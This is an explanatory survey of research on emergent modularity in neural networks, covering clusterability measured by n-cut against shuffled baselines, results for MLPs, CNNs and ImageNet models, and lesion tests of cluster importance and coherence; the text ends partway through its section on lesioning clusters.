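# Emergent modularity in small convolutional and recurrent neural networks, and whether it extends to transformers

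## What counts as a module, and which networks were examined

A neural network shows emergent modularity when it divides into parts with separate jobs during ordinary training, although nobody built the parts in or rewarded the network for forming them. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which training changes a little at a time so that the program makes fewer errors on examples. Between about 2018 and 2022, several groups looked for such parts in image classifiers and in small networks that read sequences. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the systems behind today's chatbots, using 46 tasks that cover language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning.

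The early groups got different answers partly because they meant different things by "part". Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, liken modularity to artistic beauty, which people value without being able to define. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, survey uses of the word from biology to system design and find no universally agreed definition. The loosest usable definition is that a module is a part of a network that an observer can tell apart from the rest by its connections or by its function, and the difficulty lies in how those two criteria relate.

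### The networks

A neuron, or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), neurons are arranged in layers, and each one receives the activation of every neuron in the layer before. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. Such a network starts out with 65,536 weights between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers and no obvious way to divide its neurons into groups.

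A convolutional network (CNN) processes images by sliding small filters across them. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. Because every position in a channel uses the same weights, Filan and colleagues treat the whole channel as a single neuron, and most work on modules in CNNs does the same. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, instead count every position in every channel separately, because they found that positions within one channel can respond most strongly to different images. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has 256 units if each channel counts as one and 43,264 if each position does.

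A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory cell, a store of numbers that persists from step to step. Its gates are small layers of neurons whose outputs control how much of the store to keep, how much new material to write in and how much to pass on. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that gates make neurons the wrong place to look for modules. The current input and the network's stored state can both control a gate, and they reach the same gate neurons through different weights. Two functions could therefore share all their neurons but use separate weights. Csordás and colleagues search for modules among individual weights instead, because they see the weights as doing the computing and the neurons as doing little more than carrying signals.

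Transformers, the networks underneath large language models, alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers then process each position on its own. A feed-forward layer is a small MLP, and Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write it as a sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) vᵢ

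Here x is the list of numbers that represents one word in its context, wᵢ holds the weights leading into neuron i, vᵢ holds the weights leading out of it, and σ is the nonlinear function. The formula omits the constant terms for simplicity. Because the neurons' contributions are added together, and the order of terms in a sum does not matter, a researcher can sort the neurons of a trained transformer into groups, usually called experts, without changing its output. Zhang and colleagues estimate that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so the analysis leaves out about a third of the model.

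### Structure and function

Engineers have long designed modular networks. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) classifies the methods by whether the designer manipulates the division of the data, the wiring, the way the modules form, or the way their outputs combine. A designed module is not evidence that training alone produces modules. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, however, a module can be partly designed and partly emergent. The designer fixes the boundaries of the experts before training but does not assign them functions, so if the neurons for a particular function end up in one expert, that specialization is emergent.

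Filan and colleagues define structural modularity as the extent to which a network splits into sets of neurons with strong connections inside each set and weak connections between sets. This definition refers only to the learned weights, so measuring it requires neither running the network nor having any data. A common measure from graph theory is Q, which Amer and Maul derive as the share of all connections that fall within groups, minus the share expected if the same connections were placed at random while each neuron kept its number of connections. Q is zero when the grouping does no better than chance, and it cannot exceed 0.5 when there are two groups of equal size.

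Csordás and colleagues study functional modularity, in which a module is the subset of weights responsible for a target function, such as one sub-task of the original task, wherever those weights lie in the network. They ask whether networks specialize, using different modules for very different functions, and whether they reuse the same module when the same function is needed in two places. A network that doesn't specialize is not modular in their sense. A network that specializes but doesn't reuse modules has learned the same function separately for each place.

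Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules and list further properties of a functional module. It should carry out only part of the overall task, respond only to certain kinds of input, have limited access to outside information, and leave the other modules working if it is damaged. They link these properties to experimental methods. Recordings of activity give evidence about which inputs a part responds to, and lesions, which switch a part off, give evidence about whether the others still work without it. An experiment that establishes one of these properties does not establish the rest.

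The same two authors supply a small, clean case of structure without function. They built a network from two halves. Each half sees its own picture of a handwritten digit, and the whole network must return one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. In principle each half needs a single bit from its neighbour, namely whether the other digit is odd. The experimenters set p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually exist, and for this design

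Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

At p = 0.11, Q is about 0.4, which most people would call strongly modular. In the 2025 experiments, which used 25 neurons in each half, the halves specialized only weakly even above that level. In the 2021 experiments, which used 100 neurons per half, two of the three measures of specialization began to rise only once Q passed 0.49, which corresponds to fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The third measure, based on weight masks, rose somewhat earlier. The experimenters imposed the structure of these toy networks rather than letting it emerge from training, so the results don't show how often real networks look like this, but they do show that function can't be inferred directly from structure.

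Conversely, two functions could use entirely separate weights but the same neurons, as in the LSTM gates, and a method that sorts neurons into clusters would not detect the separation.

### Why anyone wants modules

Interpretability research tries to work out from a network's weights and activations how it arrives at its outputs. Nobody can do this for a large network all at once. Filan and colleagues say modules are attractive because an analyst could work out what each one does and then combine the findings into an account of the whole. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, hope to describe networks at a level above the single neuron, using software that screens for groups of neurons worth a closer look. Modules would also help with changing a network. Sun and Guyon observe that model editing, which means repairing one specific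 behaviour of a trained network without damaging the rest, assumes that the behaviour is separable. Csordás and colleagues note that if different skills use different weights, teaching the network a new skill need not overwrite an old one.

The easiest version of this programme works only if structure and function coincide. An analyst would cluster the weights and then identify each cluster's function. If the clusters have no functions, clustering them doesn't help. If the functions exist but don't match the clusters, the analyst has to look for each function separately and must know in advance which ones to look for. The weight-mask method of Csordás and colleagues has this requirement, since training a mask requires a target task.

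### What the comparisons rule out

Filan and colleagues set the number of clusters in advance, normally to 12, and their algorithm will return that many from any network, even one with little or no structure. The clusters therefore need to be compared with a baseline, and three comparisons recur in this literature.

One comparison is with an untrained network of the same design, to check that learning produced the effect. Baek and colleagues showed pictures of faces and other objects to untrained AlexNets with random weights. Across 100 networks, they found an average of 250 units in the last convolutional layer that responded significantly more to faces. Their statistical threshold would let through about forty of the layer's units by chance, so chance alone does not explain the result, and the units also preferred faces in pictures that had not been used to select them. These units make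 up only about 0.6% of the layer, but a researcher who found 250 face units in a trained AlexNet and credited them to training would have been wrong. Weight masks carry the same risk, because a mask can select a subnetwork that performs well even from random weights. Béna and Goodman therefore checked that their masks did substantially better on trained networks before relying on them.

In another comparison, Filan and colleagues shuffle the trained weights within each layer of an MLP 50 times and cluster each shuffled copy. Shuffling preserves the number of zero weights and the sizes of the rest, and changes only which neurons they connect. Training makes weights uneven, and any unevenness produces some clustering, so a network that clusters better than its shuffled copies must owe the difference to how its weights are arranged. This test measures only relative modularity. *Pruned Neural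 Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the same work, cautions that trained networks remain "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", though less so than untrained or shuffled ones.

The remaining comparison is with random groups of neurons. Switching off fifty neurons in almost any layer will probably hurt performance, whether or not the fifty belong together, and some layers tolerate losses worse than others. Hod and colleagues therefore compare each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Zhang and colleagues similarly calculate how many of a transformer's neurons for a given function would fall in one expert by chance. Beating random groups shows that the boundaries are better than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show that each group has a single job a person could name.

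A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. The face units in the random AlexNet differ from what chance would produce, but they did not come from learning. A cluster that passes the shuffling test may have no specific function.

### Earlier models, and how the recent findings came to be summarized

Work on this question dates to at least the late 1980s, when researchers built small "connectionist" networks as models of the brain. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, investigated why primates identify objects in one cortical pathway and process their location in another. They trained networks to report both the identity and the position of a shape. Some networks connected every hidden neuron to every output, while others had one group of hidden neurons for the "what" outputs and another for the "where"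 outputs. The split helped only in some circumstances, and its advantage depended on both streams having enough resources. The researchers had designed this split themselves, whereas Chernjavsky and Moody (1989), in *Note on Development of Modularity in Simple Cortical Models*, came closer to emergent modularity. They began with a uniform layer of simulated cells, in which localized patches of activity arose without being designed. Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens connections between cells active at the same time, then made these patches permanent in the wiring. Hebbian learning does not work by reducing an error, so the result does not carry over to networks that learn that way. In the 1990s much of the work was on engineering modular networks; Amer and Maul cite a 1998 comparison of ten modular designs on two datasets. They also recount a 2005 proposal by Kashtan and Alon that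 evolution produces modular networks when its goals keep changing but share sub-goals.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced their study of transformers by crediting Hod and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues, and Dobs and colleagues with discovering naturally emerging modular structures in "CNNs and LSTMs". That description is accurate for the three studies taken together, but only Csordás and colleagues examined LSTMs. Hod and colleagues examined only image classifiers, both MLPs and CNNs. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied face and object recognition in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, and the figure caption in Medical Xpress (2022) identifies their networks as CNNs.

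Csordás and colleagues had already tested a transformer on SCAN, a dataset in which the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Zhang and colleagues added *pre-trained* transformers, which first learn from a large body of general text, and they word their claim that way. The three groups also looked for different things. Hod and colleagues tested clusters of neurons, Csordás and colleagues tested sets of weights, and Dobs and colleagues asked whether one network would separate two tasks. The only group in the list that examined an LSTM also reported that its networks specialize but mostly fail to reuse what they have learned, which is much less than "modular" suggests to most readers.

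## Clustering the weights of trained image classifiers

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to find modules from the weights of a trained network. They grouped neurons with similar connection patterns, so two neurons belong together if they take input from the same neurons in the layer before and send output to the same neurons in the layer after. Standard methods for finding communities in a network look for groups whose members connect mostly with one another, so they can't find a group within one layer of an MLP, where neurons have no connections with each other.

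They trained their networks with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the training error and so pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They then discarded every connection below a threshold and treated the rest as equal. For each layer, they fitted a statistical model in which each community has its own probability of connecting to each neuron in the two neighbouring layers. They assigned each neuron to the community that best explained its connections.

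To check the method, the experimenters generated data from three small, independent networks, merged the inputs and outputs, and trained one larger network on the result. The method recovered the three parts. When they added links between the three small networks, the method still separated them almost correctly with up to seven links and began to fail at eight. Because they had put the modules into the data, the test shows that the method can find modules, but not that ordinary data produces them.

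Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether networks with clearer communities perform better. They trained networks on similar three-part data 300 times at each of several settings. Under most settings, the networks with clearer communities made smaller errors on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.61. The correlation disappeared when the three groups of inputs depended strongly on each other, and it was −0.03 on real statistics about Japanese municipalities.

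### From a network to a graph

Filan and colleagues returned to looking for densely connected groups of neurons. Neurons in the same layer aren't connected to each other, but these clusters can span several layers and so can contain connections.

The first step is to turn the network into a graph, a set of points joined by weighted lines. In an MLP, every neuron becomes a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. A line joins each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. The graph omits the biases, the constants added to each neuron's weighted sum of inputs.

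In a CNN, the points are channels. One slice of a filter, a small grid of numbers, connects each channel to each channel in the next layer, and the weight of the line between them is the sum of the absolute values in that slice (its L1 norm). Some CNNs also use batch normalization, which divides each channel's values by their running standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor γ. Filan and colleagues apply the same two operations to the weights so that the graph reflects how strongly one channel affects another. They leave out the input layer and the final fully connected layers, so their CNN results describe only the convolutional part of the network.

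The next step scores a division of the graph. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its lines. For a cluster X, vol(X) is the sum of its neurons' degrees, and W(X, X̄) is the weight of the lines that leave it. The score for k clusters is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Each term in the n-cut is the share of one cluster's connection weight that goes outside that cluster, so a low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. A cluster that lies entirely in one layer contributes 1, because all its connections go to other layers.

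No known algorithm finds the division with the lowest n-cut in a reasonable time, so Filan and colleagues use a standard approximation called spectral clustering.

1. Put the weights of the lines in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
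3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and sort the neurons into k groups with k-means, an algorithm that gathers points around k centres.

The n-cut can be worked out by hand for a network with two inputs, a1 and a2, and two outputs, b1 and b2. The weights a1–b1 and a2–b2 are 0.9, and the two cross links are 0.1, so every neuron has degree 1. If the clusters are {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}, each has a volume of 2 and the links between them have a total weight of 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. Spectral clustering finds this division because the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue, 0.2, gives a1 and b1 one value and a2 and b2 the opposite value.

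If a shuffle puts both of the 0.9 weights on connections from a1, the best two-way split separates a2 from everything else, for an n-cut of 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8, or about 1.05. The original network is far more clusterable than this shuffled copy. However, two of the six ways to place two large weights among four connections have an n-cut of 0.2. About a third of all shuffles would therefore equal the original, so a network this small can't pass the shuffle test however cleanly it divides. A real network has vastly more possible arrangements. Filan and colleagues count a network as clearly clusterable in the relative sense if its n-cut is lower than those of all 50 shuffled copies.

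With the usual 12 clusters, dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that goes to other clusters. Twelve random clusters of equal volume would have an n-cut of about 11, since only a twelfth of each cluster's weight would stay inside it. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) sets out a known equivalence that gives the same figure. For a fixed number of clusters k, minimizing the n-cut is the same as maximizing a version of Q that divides each cluster's contribution by its total connection weight. This version of Q is zero when the n-cut is k − 1, which is 11 here.

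### Results for perceptrons

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on digit images from MNIST and clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. After ordinary training, they pruned each MLP by gradually removing 90% of its weights during further training. They expected pruning to matter because pressure to minimize connections is a plausible cause of modularity in brains. They also compared three additions to training: dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each step; the L1 penalty; and an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the weights. They ran each combination five times.

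The table lists averages for some of their networks, including CNNs. VGG is a much deeper CNN than the small CNN, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network and images | Training | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 9.88 | 10.08 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 9.70 | 10.05 | 5 of 5 |
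| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Pruned | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | L1, pruned | 9.94 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | L2, pruned | 8.52 | 8.75 | 3 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 10.64 | 10.67 | 1 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Pruned | 10.38 | 10.06 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 9.97 | 9.95 | 0 of 5 |
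| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Untrained MLPs have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so plain training lowers the n-cut slightly and pruning lowers it much more. In the digit and clothing experiments, every MLP trained without an L1 or L2 penalty was more clusterable than all its shuffles. Dropout widened this gap, most clearly after pruning. The effect is modest. In the most clusterable of these MLPs, about 68% of a typical cluster's connection weight still leads out of the cluster, compared with roughly 86% before training.

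Pruning could have produced this result by leaving a pattern of connections that happens to divide well into clusters. To test this, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the surviving weights of some pruned MLPs, which changed the strengths of the connections but kept their pattern. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones but less clusterable than the trained networks, so both the pattern of connections and their strengths contribute.

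Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that dropout has a similar effect on a different kind of cluster. They grouped hidden neurons in simple fully connected networks by similarity of function rather than by wiring, then calculated Q for the groups. Dropout raised Q dramatically, while penalties on the weights had smaller effects. The agreement suggests that dropout's effect on the n-cut reflects more than a quirk in the weights.

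The penalties had irregular effects in Filan and colleagues' experiments. Before pruning, both lowered the n-cut of MLPs, but they lowered that of the shuffled copies further. The gap was largest for a pruned L1 network, which had an n-cut of about 10, compared with less than 5 for its shuffled copies. A likely reason is that the penalty leaves a few large weights concentrated on certain neurons. Shuffling scatters those weights across the layer, where they form small groups with hardly any connections to the rest, and this lowers the n-cut.

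### Convolutional networks

The earlier 2020 paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, examined only MLPs trained on small images. When Filan and colleagues extended the work to CNNs, the clear pattern did not hold. In their small CNN, which has three convolutional layers of 64 channels, pruning lowered the average n-cut on clothing images from 10.64 to 10.38. The average for random shuffles of the network's weights fell further, from 10.67 to 10.06, so the pruned CNN was less clusterable than its average shuffle. Across both image collections and all forms of regularization, none of the 40 pruned small CNNs was more clusterable than all its shuffles.

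Before pruning, the small CNNs trained with an L2 penalty were an exception. On digits they averaged 8.05, against 10.25 for their shuffles, and all five runs passed the test. After pruning, their average rose to 10.75, above the shuffles' 9.76. It is doubtful that the penalty built real modules, since the clustering disappeared when the least important weights were removed.

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks weren't relatively clusterable either. Filan and colleagues trained VGG networks under ten conditions, five runs each, and only 10 of the 50 networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. Nine of those ten were trained with both dropout and pruning. Dropout is standard for this kind of network but pruning is not, so the result is little evidence that modules emerge in image classifiers trained in the usual way.

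Better support comes from six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without aiming for modularity. Each of the six (two VGGs, three ResNets and an Inception-V3) was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but in some cases the margin was tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125 against an average of 4.185 for its shuffled copies, a difference that is statistically secure only because the copies' standard deviation was 0.001. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.94. Almost all of its clusterability comes from its design, because it is built from parallel branches that shuffling the weights leaves intact. VGG-16 had a larger margin, 7.80 against 8.21.

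### Do the clusters come from separate sub-tasks?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusterability arises when different parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image contains two narrowed pictures side by side. In the "same" version, both pictures belong to one class, and the network must identify that class. In the "different" version, the classes are random, and the network must add the two class numbers and output the last digit of the sum. The second task favors a network that processes each picture separately and combines the answers at the end.

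For pruned MLPs trained on digits, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffles' average on the "different" task and only 0.11 below it on the "same" task. With clothing, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the absolute n-cut was higher on the "different" task. The two tasks differ in difficulty as well as in whether the pictures are independent, since networks reached about 99% accuracy on matching digits and 92% on sums. The n-cut also doesn't show whether one cluster processed the left picture and another the right.

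CNNs apply the same filters everywhere in an image, which makes a side-by-side layout a poor fit, so the experimenters put the two pictures in separate input channels to make a "stack" dataset. CNNs trained on pairs of different pictures were somewhat more clusterable than those trained on matching pairs. But only 4 of the 10 unpruned networks trained on different pictures were more clusterable than all their shuffles, and none of the 10 pruned ones were.

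Other tasks gave mixed evidence. One MLP took two numbers, x and y, and calculated 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, such as x² and xy², with or without a constant. An efficient network would compute each term once and then combine the terms. The pruned networks had an average n-cut of 8.01, against 9.30 for their shuffles, one of the larger gaps among the MLPs. In another experiment, the network had to recognize digits in some images and count vertical lines in others. If different regions of a network specialized in different types of image, networks trained on the mixture should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either type alone. Instead, their n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Filan and colleagues warn that the line images are artificial, but the result counts against their original hypothesis.

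Experiments on images of pure noise with random labels checked whether clusterability is an automatic by-product of the small weight adjustments made in training or requires the network to learn something. With 60,000 noise images, the MLPs couldn't learn the labels and stayed at chance accuracy (10%). Before pruning, their n-cuts were about 10.28, the same as for untrained networks. After pruning, their n-cuts fell, but those of the shuffles fell equally, and none of the 20 networks passed the test. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

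The experimenters then cut the set to 3,000 noise images, few enough to memorize. All ten networks without dropout learned every label, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. With dropout, average accuracy was only 21%, and six of the ten networks were more clusterable than all of their shuffles. To become clusterable, a network therefore has to fit its data, not just adjust its weights.

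But this finding also weakens the case for treating the clusters as meaningful parts. Noise images with random labels contain no strokes, shapes or sub-tasks for a module to handle, but the networks that memorized them still averaged 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles. That gap is slightly larger than the one for the pruned digit networks without dropout, which averaged 8.88 against 9.18. A gap of this size therefore doesn't require a task with natural parts.

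### Making networks more clusterable

Filan and colleagues also tried to produce clusterability on purpose. One method penalizes the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian during training, because low values mean that the graph divides easily. They applied it to a small MLP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and digit images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Computing eigenvalues for larger networks took a lot of computation, mostly because of a coding problem that they discovered late. After pruning, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and raised the number of networks that passed the shuffle test from four to seven out of ten. Accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty improved only absolute clusterability. The n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but the average for the shuffled networks also fell, to 8.14.

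The other method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which preserves the average size of the weights. Training then proceeds as usual. Pruned digit MLPs finished with an average n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88 and lost no accuracy. So ordinary training is compatible with strong clustering, even though it doesn't produce it from an ordinary random start. A milder version, with factors of 0.8 and 2.8, had much weaker effects in small CNNs, and none of the VGG networks started this way passed the test.

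### Weak points in the measure

The eigenvalue penalty exposed a general problem with the n-cut, which can change even when the network's function does not. ReLU neurons output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums through unchanged, so doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs the same. The graph's weights do change, however, and its n-cut may change with them. Training under the penalty could therefore lower the n-cut without making the network more modular. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescaled every hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed overall size after each training step. Their main measurements use the weights as training left them, so some differences between networks may reflect only how the same function is spread over the weights.

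The result also depends on the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment on pruned MLPs with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, against 320 shuffles, and nearly all the networks were more clusterable than every shuffle. With 2 clusters, none of the 40 networks were. Trained and shuffled networks both had n-cuts between 0.31 and 0.33, compared with about 1 for a random split, probably because the best two-way split separates the early layers from the late ones. If all the weights in one of these MLPs were the same size, cutting it between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34. Shuffling weights within layers doesn't change the n-cut of such a split, so the comparison can't distinguish trained networks from shuffled ones.

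The n-cut is also misleading when clusters differ greatly in size. Some MLPs trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts close to zero because small groups of neurons had almost no connections to the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues judged that these values didn't reflect most of the network, and they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. Their judgement is reasonable, but it means they selected the L2 networks partly by the quantity they were measuring.

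Other papers make several of these choices differently. In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) points out that nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, and so arranges the neurons in a tree, according to their correlations with inputs and outputs, which lets an analyst examine coarse or fine groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) rescales each neuron's incoming weights to the same overall size before analysing them, which removes much of the freedom to rescale. It then sorts the eigenvalues of the Laplacian in increasing order, finds the largest jump, and takes the number of eigenvalues before it as the number of modules.

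Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each weight, so a strong negative weight, through which one neuron suppresses another, links the two in the graph just as a positive weight would. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this with a signed version of Q. The score rises when a cluster contains more positive connection weight than its neurons' totals would predict, and falls when it contains more negative weight than predicted. The paper runs k-means with five random restarts for each number of clusters from 2 to 10, and keeps the division with the highest score. It applies this corrected measure to recurrent networks and doesn't retest the image classifiers.

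Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about ordinary training. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, they want clusters that an analyst can study independently. Using their own measure of clusterability, they found that the clusters of pre-trained models were heavily intertwined, so they trained networks to be modular. Their conclusion fits the absolute n-cuts of Filan and colleagues better than the relative ones, since clusters are hard to study separately when two-thirds of their connection weight goes outside the cluster.

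### From a cluster to its function

Even a perfect clustering of the weights would not show what each cluster does. Neurons can instead be grouped directly by function, but the groups depend on how function is measured. Lange and colleagues compared measures based on how neurons respond to changes in the input with measures based on how neurons affect the output. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but the groups produced by the two kinds had little in common.

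Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, acknowledged that their earlier method showed only which inputs and outputs a community was mainly connected to, and that these results changed greatly with the threshold they chose for a connection. They therefore added two measurements that require running the network. They measured how much a community depends on an input by replacing that input with its average value and recording the change in the community's activity. They measured how much the community contributes to each output by replacing the community's activity with its average and recording the change in that output, which is a milder intervention than the lesions other researchers have used.

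Watanabe and colleagues tried this on a network that classified simple drawings, such as hearts, arrows and faces, in images of 20 × 20 pixels. One community consisted of the pixels at the centre, and it mattered most for recognizing crosses, ribbons and faces. Crosses and ribbons have two lines that meet at the centre, while faces are blank there. The measurements showed that the network used those pixels, but not whether it was detecting lines or their absence. Several other communities used such similar inputs, or affected such similar outputs, that the researchers found it difficult to identify each one's specific role.

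## Switching off clusters of neurons

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* included an exploratory attempt to find out how much each cluster of neurons contributes to a network's performance. Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic attempt in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, by switching off clusters in trained image classifiers. They revised the paper in 2022 and retitled it *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*.

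They trained five copies each of an MLP and a small CNN on handwritten digits, and five VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with dropout and an L2 penalty. They also used ResNet-18, VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks already trained on ImageNet. Networks like the small CNNs and the CIFAR-10 VGGs had mostly failed the shuffle test for clusterability, so finding a cluster with a clear function in one of them would be surprising.

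### Importance and coherence

Only a person can judge whether a group of neurons performs a sub-task that people can understand, so Hod and colleagues wanted a test that software could run on hundreds of groups. They started from an idealized modular network in which every sub-task is necessary for good performance, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and each group performs only one. Removing any group from such a network would damage performance, because no other group could perform its sub-task. They call a group with this property important. The neurons in a group would also respond to the same features of an image, since they would all serve the same sub-task, and they call a group with this second property coherent.

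To measure importance, the experimenters set every weight into and out of a group to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on test images. If accuracy rose instead, they counted the drop as zero. They measured coherence in three ways:

- **Class range.** They recorded the drop in accuracy for each class separately and subtracted the smallest drop from the largest. A lesion that costs 30 percentage points on cats and 2 on trucks has a range of 28. A lesion that costs 16 points on both has a range of zero, although the average damage is the same.
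- **Visualization score.** They adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to excite the group as strongly as possible, then added up the sizes of its neurons' activations. A high score means that a single image can excite the whole group.
- **Output entropy.** They showed the network this optimized image and measured how widely its prediction spread over the classes. If the group's preferred pattern belongs to one class, the prediction should be concentrated and the entropy low.

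### Four ways to form the groups

Hod and colleagues grouped the neurons by spectral clustering, using 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet ones. They built the graph for clustering either from the sizes of the weights, as Filan and colleagues had done, or from the neurons' activations. In the second kind of graph, the strength of the link between two neurons is the square of their Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two neurons' activations rank the images. Because the correlation is squared, two neurons whose activations always move in opposite directions count as closely related.

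They also clustered at two scales, either the whole network at once or each layer separately, using its connections to the neighbouring layers. This gave four partitionings per network. A whole-network cluster can span several layers, so they tested its neurons one layer at a time and called each layer's set a subcluster. They skipped subclusters that contained a single neuron or an entire layer.

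They made the same measurements on 19 random groups of neurons for each subcluster. These groups match the subcluster in size and layer, so neither size nor layer can explain a large effect.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

A subcluster and its 19 random groups make 20 measurements. The subcluster's percentile gives its place among them, centred within its slot, so it can take the values 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. A subcluster that does more damage than all 19 random groups gets 0.025, and one that does less than all of them gets 0.975. For a network with n subclusters, the Fisher statistic is

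F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the percentile of subcluster i. If the clustering were no better than chance, all 20 values would be equally likely, and F would average 0.98. A higher F means that unusually many subclusters came near the top of their comparisons.

The logarithm gives the top-ranked subclusters far more influence than the bottom ones. Suppose a network has five subclusters, with percentiles of 0.025, 0.025, 0.525, 0.725 and 0.975. Their average is 0.455, close to the middle, and the median subcluster is slightly worse than chance. But each 0.025 adds 3.69 to the sum, while the 0.975 adds only 0.03, so the two important subclusters raise F to 1.67, well above chance.

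Hod and colleagues get a p-value by comparing 2nF with a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With five subclusters, an F of 1.67 has a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant. With fifty subclusters and the same mix of percentiles, F would be the same but the p-value would be below 0.0001. A tiny p-value can therefore reflect a large number of subclusters rather than a strong tendency. For the networks with five copies, the researchers averaged the five p-values and calculated how often chance would produce an average that low. After correcting for the number of tests, they counted p-values of 0.025 or less as significant.

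A separate effect measure averages a score across subclusters. If lesioning a subcluster lowers accuracy by x, and lesioning its random groups lowers it by μ on average, the subcluster scores 2x/(x + μ). Scores range from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means that lesioning the subcluster does as much damage as lesioning its average random group, and a score of 1.05 means that it does about 10% more.

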